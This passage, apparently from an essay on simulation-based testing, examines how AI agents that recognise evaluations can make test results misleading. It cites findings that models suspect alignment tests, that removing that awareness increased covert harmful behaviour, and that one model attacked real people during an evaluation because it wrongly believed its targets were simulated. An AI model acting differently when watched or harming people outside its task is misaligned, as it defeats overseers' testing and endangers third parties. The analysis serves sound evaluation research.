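| Reward | a goal that omits part of the task | fees and delays that the test doesn't count |

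Their main example comes from an earlier study of requests in different languages. When the requests were in Chinese instead of English, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for the Chinese model Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. An English-only test would not have shown this weakness.

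The paper recommends domain randomization, for example by adding typing errors, misleading tools and random timeouts to the tests. This is sensible for problems that developers can list but, as with robots, they can't randomize an effect they haven't thought of. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't measure how much randomization would narrow the gap for a deployed agent.

### When the agent can tell a test from real use

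A braking policy behaves differently in a simulator only if the simulator gives it different measurements. A language model may also notice that it is in a test and act on that, much as a car with memory can work out which road it is on. Here, though, the ability weakens the evidence from simulation. Even a perfect copy of the real environment's dynamics is then not enough, because the designer also has to assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

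A simple calculation shows what this assumption requires. Let q be the share of test runs that the agent treats as tests, and r the share of real runs that it treats as tests. Let C_T be its average cost when it believes it is in a test, and C_R its average cost when it doesn't. If nothing else differs,

real cost − test cost = (q − r)(C_R − C_T).

The harm rate in tests equals the real rate if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't affect what it does. Suppose instead that the agent believes it is in a test in 96% of test runs (q) and 10% of real runs (r), and that it causes harm in 1% of runs when it believes this and in 5% when it doesn't. The tests would show harm in about 1.2% of runs, but the real rate would be 4.6%.

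The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI published the result in December 2026 with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives the figure.

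This finding makes it hard to assume that the model couldn't tell it was in a test, but it doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, so 96% is at most a rough upper estimate of q. The finding doesn't include values for r, C_T or C_R. A model that raised the same possibility in 96% of real tasks would have no gap of this kind.

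Given this figure, a clean test result proves less. Bounding a failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 passes, but only about 12 of those would come from runs in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test. Twelve passes bound the failure rate at 22% at the same confidence. Even those 12 runs may not represent real use, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

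Anthropic has published a measure that is closer to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an investigator with access to the model's internal workings, who looked for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2, these signs were connected to a concrete choice that the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the change in the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, the formula cannot be applied, because C_R − C_T cannot be calculated from a count of runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test.

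### Evidence in both directions

Experiments that change a model's beliefs can estimate this difference, but their results differ. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This would mean that tests make a model look safer than it is.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six of the models they studied at OpenAI doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The study covered long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially,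 in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

Both results can be true, because they concern different models, tasks and kinds of behaviour. An agent that hides misconduct from an examiner has a reason to behave well in a test, while one that misreads a warning as part of a puzzle may behave worse. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness of being tested by always adding a margin in the same direction, and has to set the size of any margin by comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track that comparison directly.

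An agent can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

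In the formula, r is not zero. A model can believe that nothing is real even when its actions have real consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the model thought that nothing was real. The incident also broke an assumption behind all testing in simulators, that actions there have no real consequences. Whether that assumption holds depends on how well the test environment is sealed off, not on how accurately it copies the world.

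Developers can rely less on the tests if they also monitor agents in real use. This safeguard is weaker than it was, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

### How often reality falls outside the family

These cases are not enough to estimate a loss rate. On each of the three X-43A flights, the vehicle did something the simulations had not predicted, and one vehicle was lost. One loss in three flights gives a 95% confidence interval for the loss rate from under 1% to about 91%. Even that range assumes the flights were alike, but NASA changed the rocket, the models and the launch altitude after the first.

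The cases are also not a random sample, because they come from investigations of accidents and reviews of widely used simulators. Suppose companies release 1,000 systems on simulation evidence, and 100 of them behave in a way that no simulator predicted. Ten of those 100 cause an accident. If investigators examine only those ten, it will seem that unpredicted behavior always leads to an accident, when it does so one time in ten. Nobody will learn that 10% of the systems behaved in unpredicted ways, because nobody compared the other 990 with their simulations.

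Near misses are the most informative part of the missing record. They can reveal an unmodelled effect before it causes damage, but operators may never look for such effects if the machine worked. The account of the 2004 flights is valuable because the engineers compared two successes with the predictions as closely as others had examined the failure. If operators routinely published such comparisons, including the uneventful ones, readers could see how often real systems leave the simulated range and how much harm follows.
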